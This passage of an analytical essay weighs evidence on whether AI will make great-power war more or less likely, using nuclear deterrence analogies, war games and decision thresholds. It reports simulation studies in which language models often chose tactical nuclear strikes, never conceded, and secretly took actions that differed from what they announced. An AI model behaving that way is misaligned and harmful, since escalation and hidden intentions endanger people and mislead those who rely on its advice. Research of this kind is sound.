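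Governments could also count missiles, at least roughly, and Cold War arms control relied on this. They can count advanced chips too, and Hatz describes a study arguing that focusing on chips could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is more doubtful, because smugglers have reportedly moved many advanced chips into China and better algorithms get more out of each chip. It is again unclear how much deterrence depended on counting, since many Americans greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s and no war followed.

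Such mistakes mattered less because the value of nuclear weapons levels off. A state that can already destroy its rival's cities gains little from more weapons. The AI Frontiers essay adds that even the oldest and crudest bomb has enormous political consequences, whereas the value of AI rises with its performance. The Bulletin's chart also lists advantages that don't plateau as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A state that underestimates its rival's arsenal by a hundred missiles can still retaliate, but one that underestimates its rival's AI by a year may have no good response. This is probably the most serious problem for the claim that AI rivals will deter each other as nuclear rivals did.

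After Hiroshima, both sides could foresee what a nuclear war would do. AI has not caused mass deaths, and several works in Hatz's review contrast the lack of agreement about its dangers with 1945. One government may see a data centre as a threat to its survival while another sees it as a business. Leaders are unlikely to fear a conflict over AI as they fear nuclear war unless they share some idea of what such a conflict would do to them.

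A state far behind in AI has no obvious way to retaliate with AI, but it can retaliate with nuclear weapons if it has them. The nuclear record applies directly to this case, without any analogy, because the submarines and missiles still exist. It is uncertain whether AI will make that record out of date. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could let one power disarm another. Rehman expects a long contest between hiding weapons and finding them, in which any advantage is brief. For example, AI might locate a submarine from tiny changes in water temperature, but it could also direct underwater drones that imitate submarines. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence that great powers will go on fearing each other's nuclear weapons than that they will fear each other's AI in the same way.

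Only nine states have nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) stresses how cheaply a model spreads once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The most advanced systems may still have few owners, because a handful of companies dominate the supply of the best chips. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. The record of deterrence between states is little help in judging how to deter small groups that have no territory to threaten. Nuclear weapons also have no aims of their own, as Rehman points out, so the record has no precedent for a state losing control of its AI.

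### Other things AI might resemble

The probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A forty-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one risk of dying this year as a smoker and another as a runner. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, so calling a forecast a personal judgement doesn't avoid it.

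AI can also be compared to air power instead of nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, many strategists expected bombers to decide wars quickly by destroying cities. Fear of bombing helped make British leaders cautious in 1938, but it did not prevent war in 1939, and Germany fought on through years of air raids. If AI is like the bomber, governments will overestimate how decisive it is and may still go to war.

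Ideas from nuclear strategy have also failed when applied to conventional air power. According to Gavin, the Johnson administration bombed North Vietnam in measured steps because of ideas about coercion that Schelling had developed largely with nuclear rivals in mind. The bombing was meant to send signals and change North Vietnam's incentives, but North Vietnam did not give in. One likely reason is that the threat of gradually heavier conventional bombing is much less frightening than that of nuclear war.

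Cyber operations suggest a different forecast. Governments have broken into each other's networks for decades, and this has rarely led to open fighting. If AI conflict follows the same pattern, it will consist mostly of theft and sabotage that governments can deny, and the likelihood of great-power war will change little.

*Engines of Power* (2021) explores a further possibility, that AI will transform armed forces as electricity did. Jeffrey Ding bases his doubts about quick dominance on such technologies. Rehman notes that they take years or decades to spread and often reward wide adoption more than invention. Unlike electricity, though, AI can speed up research into itself. The AI Frontiers essay also favours comparisons with technologies like electricity and combustion engines, but allows that superintelligence might be an exception.

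We can show how much the choice matters by applying Laplace's rule of succession again, now counting a technology as a success if it made great-power war rarer. The second class in the table contains inventions that people expected to end war. Alfred Nobel hoped his explosives might do so, Orville Wright had expected the aeroplane to, and Robert Oppenheimer said in 1946 that the atomic bomb had made the prospect of future war "unendurable".

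| Class | Members | Successes | Chance that AI makes great-power war rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can destroy a country within hours | Nuclear weapons | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Inventions that people expected to end war | Dynamite, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, computers | 0 of 3 | 20% |

These percentages are not useful as forecasts, because the classes are tiny and other members could just as reasonably have been chosen. They also depend on what caused the peace. If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons do not count as a success, and the first estimate falls to 33 per cent. If Gat is right that industry made peace more profitable than conquest, steam power counts as a success, and the last estimate rises to 40 per cent. If both are right, the general-purpose technologies give a higher estimate than the class that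 includes nuclear weapons.

It makes more sense to choose a reference class for each question than one for AI as a whole. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, does this for regulation. He thinks nuclear governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, while the internet is a better model for AI that poses little risk. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain, he looks to genetic engineering. The same approach works for questions about war. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how fast an AI lead would become military strength, but the nuclear crises are the best available evidence of how leaders would behave if they feared annihilation.

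### If no analogy is good enough

One objection is that every past technology differs from AI in some important way, so standards this strict for analogies would leave no evidence. Sometimes an analogy is the only evidence available, but that doesn't make it stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of marks on the necks of ancient clay pots from the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to identify their own pots in a shared kiln, and this comparison may be the only way to find out what the old marks meant.

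We can also discount an analogy without rejecting it. Suppose that if AI has the necessary features, the nuclear record favours the view that AI rivals will be cautious by a factor of four, and that if AI lacks them, the record is irrelevant. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has them, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.9. Someone who began at even odds should then be 66 per cent confident that AI rivals will be cautious, compared with 80 per cent if AI were certain to have the features.

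Philosophers call a harder version of the objection the extrapolator's circle. To check whether AI has the features that deterrence needs, a researcher may have to learn so much about AI that the nuclear record adds nothing. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, addresses this problem with comparative process tracing. Researchers who know how a drug works in rats need to compare rats and people only at the stages where the two species are most likely to differ.

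Deterrence also happens in stages, as a government learns what its rival can do, concludes that an attack would bring ruin, and holds back. AI differs most from nuclear weapons in the first two stages, which depend on the technology. The last depends mainly on how people make decisions when they are frightened, so the nuclear record remains useful evidence about it for as long as people make the decisions. Some near misses are useful evidence too. The captain of B-59 was exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, and his superiors' report left the incident out. Exhaustion, lost communications and incomplete reports are not peculiar to nuclear weapons, and they could recur in a crisis over AI.

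## Standards of evidence for claims about AI and world order

Tired officers and broken communications could turn a crisis over AI into a war, but we can't infer from this whether AI will make great-power war more or less frequent. People who make claims about its frequency can at least avoid the mistakes that have kept the nuclear dispute going. The table lists what a claim should state and the mistake each requirement is meant to prevent.

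| What the claim should state | What went wrong in the nuclear dispute | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome and the period | "Stability" had at least four meanings, and the start date decided whether Korea counted | Before belief |
| The expected rate without the technology | The same peace looked like luck at two wars per century and almost impossible by chance at twelve | Before belief |
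| The comparison world | Nobody could say how a world without the bomb would have come about | Before belief |
| Rival causes, and an observation that separates them | The bomb, NATO and the lessons of Korea all fitted a change around 1950 | Before belief |
| Evidence for each step of the mechanism | Records showed that leaders feared nuclear war, but seldom that this fear stopped a war they would otherwise have fought | Some for every step before belief; more raises confidence |
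| Effects on third parties | Comparisons of pairs of states missed proxy wars and protected allies | Before belief if the claim is about world order |
| A rule for counting near misses, fixed in advance | A researcher could count 135 Russian nuclear threats or one | Raises confidence |

"Belief" here means thinking a claim more likely than not. Someone who only predicts that the United States and China will stay at peace until 2040 needs an outcome, a period and a rate. The other requirements apply if they also claim that AI will be the reason.

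Many warnings about AI fail the test in the second row. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the usual ones: "flash wars" that start too fast for anyone to stop, shifts in how states perceive each other's power, planners who rely on brittle software, and autonomous weapons that escalate a fight by accident. All of these are plausible, but a list of dangers is not an estimate of how often wars would begin with or without AI, so it is hard to name an observation that would count against it.

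Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) do better in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which asks whether smaller wars could lead to a great-power war as AI improves. They break one route into four numbers: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often such involvement escalates, and how often de-escalation fails. They then judge separately how AI might change the great powers' involvement, the escalation and the de-escalation. They warn that they are confident only about the direction of each change, not its size. This leaves a large gap, because "every factor will probably rise" is consistent with very different increases in risk. If all four numbers rose by 5 per cent, the risk would rise by 22 per cent, but if all four doubled, it would rise sixteenfold.

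The requirement about mechanisms is stricter for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because there is no record of outcomes for AI and nearly all the available evidence is about the steps in a mechanism. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

### What evidence could arrive by 2030

Continued peace will provide almost no evidence about whether AI stabilises world order. Suppose great-power wars would begin at a rate of two per century without AI. If AI halves that rate, the chance of four years without a new war is 96 per cent, and if AI doubles it, the chance is still 85 per cent. Four years of peace would therefore favour the halved rate over the doubled one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13.

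Other evidence deserves more weight the more closely the decision-makers and their stakes resemble those of a government in a real crisis. By that test, documented decisions rank first, followed by early indicators such as changes in nuclear alert levels. War games with human players come next, then crisis simulations with language models, and finally expert forecasts.

The top category already has one candidate. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle (2026) retells the incident from a CNN story in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* and thinks it could have led to human extinction. That seems to go far beyond the known facts. Boarding the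 ship would have been a serious provocation, but both governments would have had to escalate several more times to reach nuclear war. To judge how close it came, we would need to know who caught the error, how far the orders had gone, and how China would have responded.

The incident should also be compared with what might have happened without AI. In 1993 American officials concluded that a Chinese ship called the Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors found none on board. So intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without language models. The claim to test is that AI makes such mistakes more frequent or harder to catch. Testing it also requires counting the errors AI prevents, which seldom make the news.

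Researchers could agree on a simple counting rule, such as counting every incident in which a government moves forces or prepares to use force because of an AI system's output or a rival's AI project. The Chinese ship would count, but a president's boast about winning the race would not. The exact rule matters less than whether researchers set it before they know which incidents will help their side.

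Governments take decades to open their archives, but their actions reveal some of their fears sooner. A nuclear state that expects AI to find its missiles might disperse them, raise its alert level or take its command networks offline. These signs are ambiguous, since states also modernise their arsenals for other reasons, and an order for more missiles alone would be especially hard to interpret. A change would be more informative if it followed a particular AI advance and addressed the weakness it had exposed.

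Agreements are another early indicator. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, open a channel for reporting AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel involve no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals) rather than arms control. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that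 neither side has explained how this will work.

Two governments drifting towards a confrontation might sign such texts almost as readily as two that weren't, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Agreements are better evidence when they are harder to fake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests differed only on the number of yearly on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven and Moscow would allow three. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, for which inspectors mattered most. A Chinese or American decision to let foreign inspectors into a large data centre would be strong evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to race in secret would be reluctant to make it. Using the incident channel during a real incident would also be stronger evidence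 than opening it.

### Human war games

Researchers can run the same crisis many times in a war game, which they can't do with history. The best-known war game about AI is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) studies how these games went. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises the game developers' earlier findings that companies generally race each other, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The developers also found that, in the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

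The game's results directly support the idea that fear of a rival's lead can provoke an attack, but they show only that this sometimes happens, not how often. The game is also about competition between states and companies, so its design is part of the reason that races occur. Players who order a missile strike also don't face the consequences that real leaders would.

RAND runs a larger programme. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which implies about thirteen players per session. He describes the aim as preparedness and not prediction, which is a good reason not to treat the sessions as a sample of future crises.

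One of the scenarios is still informative about one step, from beliefs about a lead to the choice of response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China has launched a crash programme to reach AGI and an American company asks Washington for help. The players had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind both. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the argument that beliefs about a lead matter more than the lead itself. But the players already held these beliefs before the exercise, and people who expect winner-takes-all outcomes may be more hawkish anyway, so hawkishness could explain both the belief and the preference for a more aggressive response.

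Organisers could fix this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that experts expect an AI lead to be permanent, and telling the rest that experts expect rivals to catch up. With 26 sessions in each half, a test would have a little over a 60 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent in the share of sessions with an attack, but only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. The nuclear dispute never had even this good a test of what people do when only one cause changes.

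Some recent games use an AI system to play the rival. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress faced an AI agent that played Beijing, and *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) evaluated an AI opponent in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Using AI makes games cheaper to repeat, but the result then depends on whether the model behaves like the Chinese or Russian government, which is much harder to check than whether it behaves plausibly.

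### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers can also replace all the human players with AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

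Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to give way.

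A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying which country the model advised and how the text framed the danger. This produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

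GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. Part of it arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about sixteen turns, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn adds up to about 28 per cent over sixteen turns, still far below 64 per cent. The rest presumably comes from the format, because Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, in a contest that always produced a winner. Real crises often end with both governments claiming success or losing interest.

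Results also vary with other details of the format. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Time pressure may explain the difference, but Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may be responsible. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. They also summarise research on prompt language, the subject of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which finds that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese.

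The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, each escalation prompt was put to a model five times. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of these prompts, and for 24 per cent of the prompts the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Payne's models played each rival only six times, in different scenarios, so a second tournament might give noticeably different percentages.

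A bigger problem for claims about world order is that Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) did compare six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the opening rounds but diverged from them later, which matters because the decisions that turn a crisis into a war tend to come late. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models chose among 27 preset actions over a simulated fourteen-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation.

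These simulations are therefore weak evidence about what governments will do, but better evidence about the advice governments may receive. The mistaken report on the Chinese ship suggests that this advice already matters. If a defence ministry finds that its model recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of cases and gives different answers when asked again, that is useful to know even if Payne's games do not resemble a real crisis.

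### Expert forecasts

Forecasts come last because they mostly combine evidence that is already available. They can still be useful if the forecasters have a good record, but the record on AI is poor, mainly because forecasters underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong records in general forecasting gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage's forecast of rapid progress has so far fared much better than Sarah Kreps's.

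Brundage's success in forecasting capabilities gives only slight support to his claim that a fast race makes war more likely, because the two questions call for different knowledge. Someone can understand training runs very well and know little about how the Chinese leadership reacts to threats. Capability forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, because large numbers of their forecasts come true or fail within months, while hardly anyone has had that chance with forecasts of great-power war.

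In 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow warned that, unless states restricted nuclear weapons, China would have them within six years and some of the world's bombs would be going off within ten. China tested its first bomb in 1964, as he had predicted. The nuclear war did not happen, either because he was wrong or because the treaties of the 1960s restricted the weapons enough to meet his condition. A reader in 1964 could easily have made the mistake of trusting his second prediction because the first had come true.

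### Two claims, graded

Two opposed claims about AI, neither testable as it stands, illustrate how the standards work. One is that threats of sabotage will keep AI rivalry stable, which is the hope behind MAIM. The other is that the prospect of one side gaining an AI lead will provoke a preventive attack.

A testable version of the sabotage claim might say that, up to the end of 2030, threats of sabotage will make war between the United States and China less likely than it would be without them, because each country will hold back its most alarming AI projects. Some of this already has support. Large data centres are vulnerable, and states have the skills to damage them. In the model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, two self-interested rivals end up choosing to sabotage each other. This result supports the prediction of sabotage more than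 the prediction of stability, because both sides would be richer if they cooperated, and the model becomes less stable when it allows for pre-emptive strikes.

No public evidence shows that the threat leads to restraint, and the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is even credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have an obvious threshold for attacking. His first point is weaker if most training happens at a few sites. His point about thresholds seems right, and it is the one that supporters of MAIM most need to answer with evidence.

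The claim about preventive attack needs a trigger. For example, if a government comes to believe by 2030 that a rival is about to gain a decisive AI lead, it will probably attack the rival's AI projects with armed force or destructive sabotage. The war games are evidence for the motive, and Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor shows that governments sometimes act on such fears when the target can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. But American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test and decided against it. Mazarr judges that neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects to fall decisively behind. If that is right, the trigger has not yet occurred, and the lack of attacks so far is not evidence against the claim.

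The probabilities in the next table are illustrative. For preventive attack, they assume that some government has come to fear a decisive lead.

| Claim | Observation by the end of 2030 | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threats keep rivalry stable | A government limits a major AI project, and good evidence shows that it feared sabotage | 20% | 2% | 10 |
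| | A government answers sabotage with armed force | 2% | 8% | 0.25 |
| | No known sabotage and no project limited | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |
| An approaching lead provokes attack | A government attacks a rival's AI project to stop it getting ahead | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| | Documents show that a government prepared an attack and called it off | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| | A government concludes that it is falling decisively behind and does not attack within two years | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

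Someone who gives the sabotage claim a 20 per cent chance should raise that to about 71 per cent after seeing a government limit a project out of fear. Most likely, nothing visible will happen, which would lower the estimate only to about 15 per cent. A clear case of a government falling behind without attacking would be more useful, since it would lower a 20 per cent estimate for the other claim to about 6 per cent.

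Other people will choose different numbers, but writing them down in advance still helps, because otherwise both sides could claim the same event as support. Suppose hackers working for one state ruin a rival's training run, and the rival repairs the damage and does nothing else. Supporters of MAIM could say that the system worked, and their opponents could say that the preventive attacks had begun. Under the definitions above, this is a preventive attack, and it supports the sabotage claim only if the victim then holds back. The two claims are less opposed than they sound, because covert attacks could easily coexist with peace between the great powers. Both could also be wrong, if leaders see AI as a commercial contest and leave each other's data centres alone.

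### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments can't wait until 2030 to decide everything, and how much evidence they need depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *c* be the cost of acting when action wasn't needed, and *d* the cost of failing to act when it was. Acting makes sense if the probability that it is needed exceeds

c / (c + d)

Suppose asking for inspections does 1 unit of damage if the rival's project is harmless, and failing to ask does 50 if it is dangerous. Asking makes sense if the probability that the project is dangerous is above 2 per cent. Suppose also that a needless missile strike does 300 units of damage, mostly because it might start a war, and that failing to strike a dangerous project does 100. Striking makes sense only if the probability is above 75 per cent. In the earlier example of imperfect spying, 32 per cent of alarms about a rival's project were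 genuine, so an alarm like that would justify asking for inspections but not a missile strike.

If leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 23 per cent and the same alarm justifies a strike. Their belief about domination therefore needs at least as much support as the intelligence about the rival's data centre.

A demanding standard of evidence need not weaken deterrence. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies a coalition of four states that vote on whether to retaliate for an apparent attack. Requiring more votes reduces mistaken retaliation but makes retaliation for a real attack less certain. The arithmetic is the same for four independent warning systems. If each detects 90 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of harmless events, the results are as follows.

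| Warnings required | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 4 | 66% | 0.2% |

In Aambø's model, an attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation is at least B / (B + C), where B is its gain from an unanswered attack and C is its loss from retaliation. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, a 10 per cent chance is enough to deter it. Even under the strictest rule in the table, the chance of retaliation is 66 per cent. Real warning systems can fail together, and Aambø admits that independent judgements are unlikely in practice. Still, a government whose retaliation would be devastating can wait for good evidence, but one that relies on sabotage must act before its rival succeeds.

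Whether a measure can be reversed also matters. Governments can close an incident channel that turns out to be useless, but they can't take back a missile strike. Delay can be irreversible too, if a company is about to release a system that nobody can control. The safest measures are those that help whichever claim is right. Frelinger and Mueller recommend judging policies by whether they avoid strategic disaster and keep options open regardless of the course AI takes. Mazarr proposes formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, together with better intelligence and more resilient infrastructure. A government could easily break such a promise, but the other two measures would still be useful if it did.

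In the nuclear dispute, each side tended to treat its own view as the default and expect the other to disprove it. Kempkey and colleagues also have to choose a default. They start from the assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power wars as a source of catastrophe, and conclude that it has poor support. But they don't estimate the risk from great-power war directly, and poor support for one view isn't enough to establish its opposite, so they sensibly ask only for further research. It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action that is harder to undo and whose harms would fall on people who had no say in it. That applies both to a government planning a preventive strike and to one racing for dominance.

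Policymakers may object that such standards would stop them from acting. No government waited for proof that deterrence worked before it built nuclear weapons, and the important decisions about AI may be made before the evidence arrives. They would be partly right, because refusing to act until a causal claim is proved is also a decision and can be reckless.

A policy can be justified even when the causal claim behind it is uncertain. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Nobody has shown that it prevented a war, but it was worth having because it cost little and would have helped whether the main danger was aggression, accident or misunderstanding. By contrast, a race for AI dominance in the name of peace can succeed only if the lead is attainable, no rival attacks first and the winner uses its power well.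 People who favour such a race therefore need evidence that all three conditions would hold.
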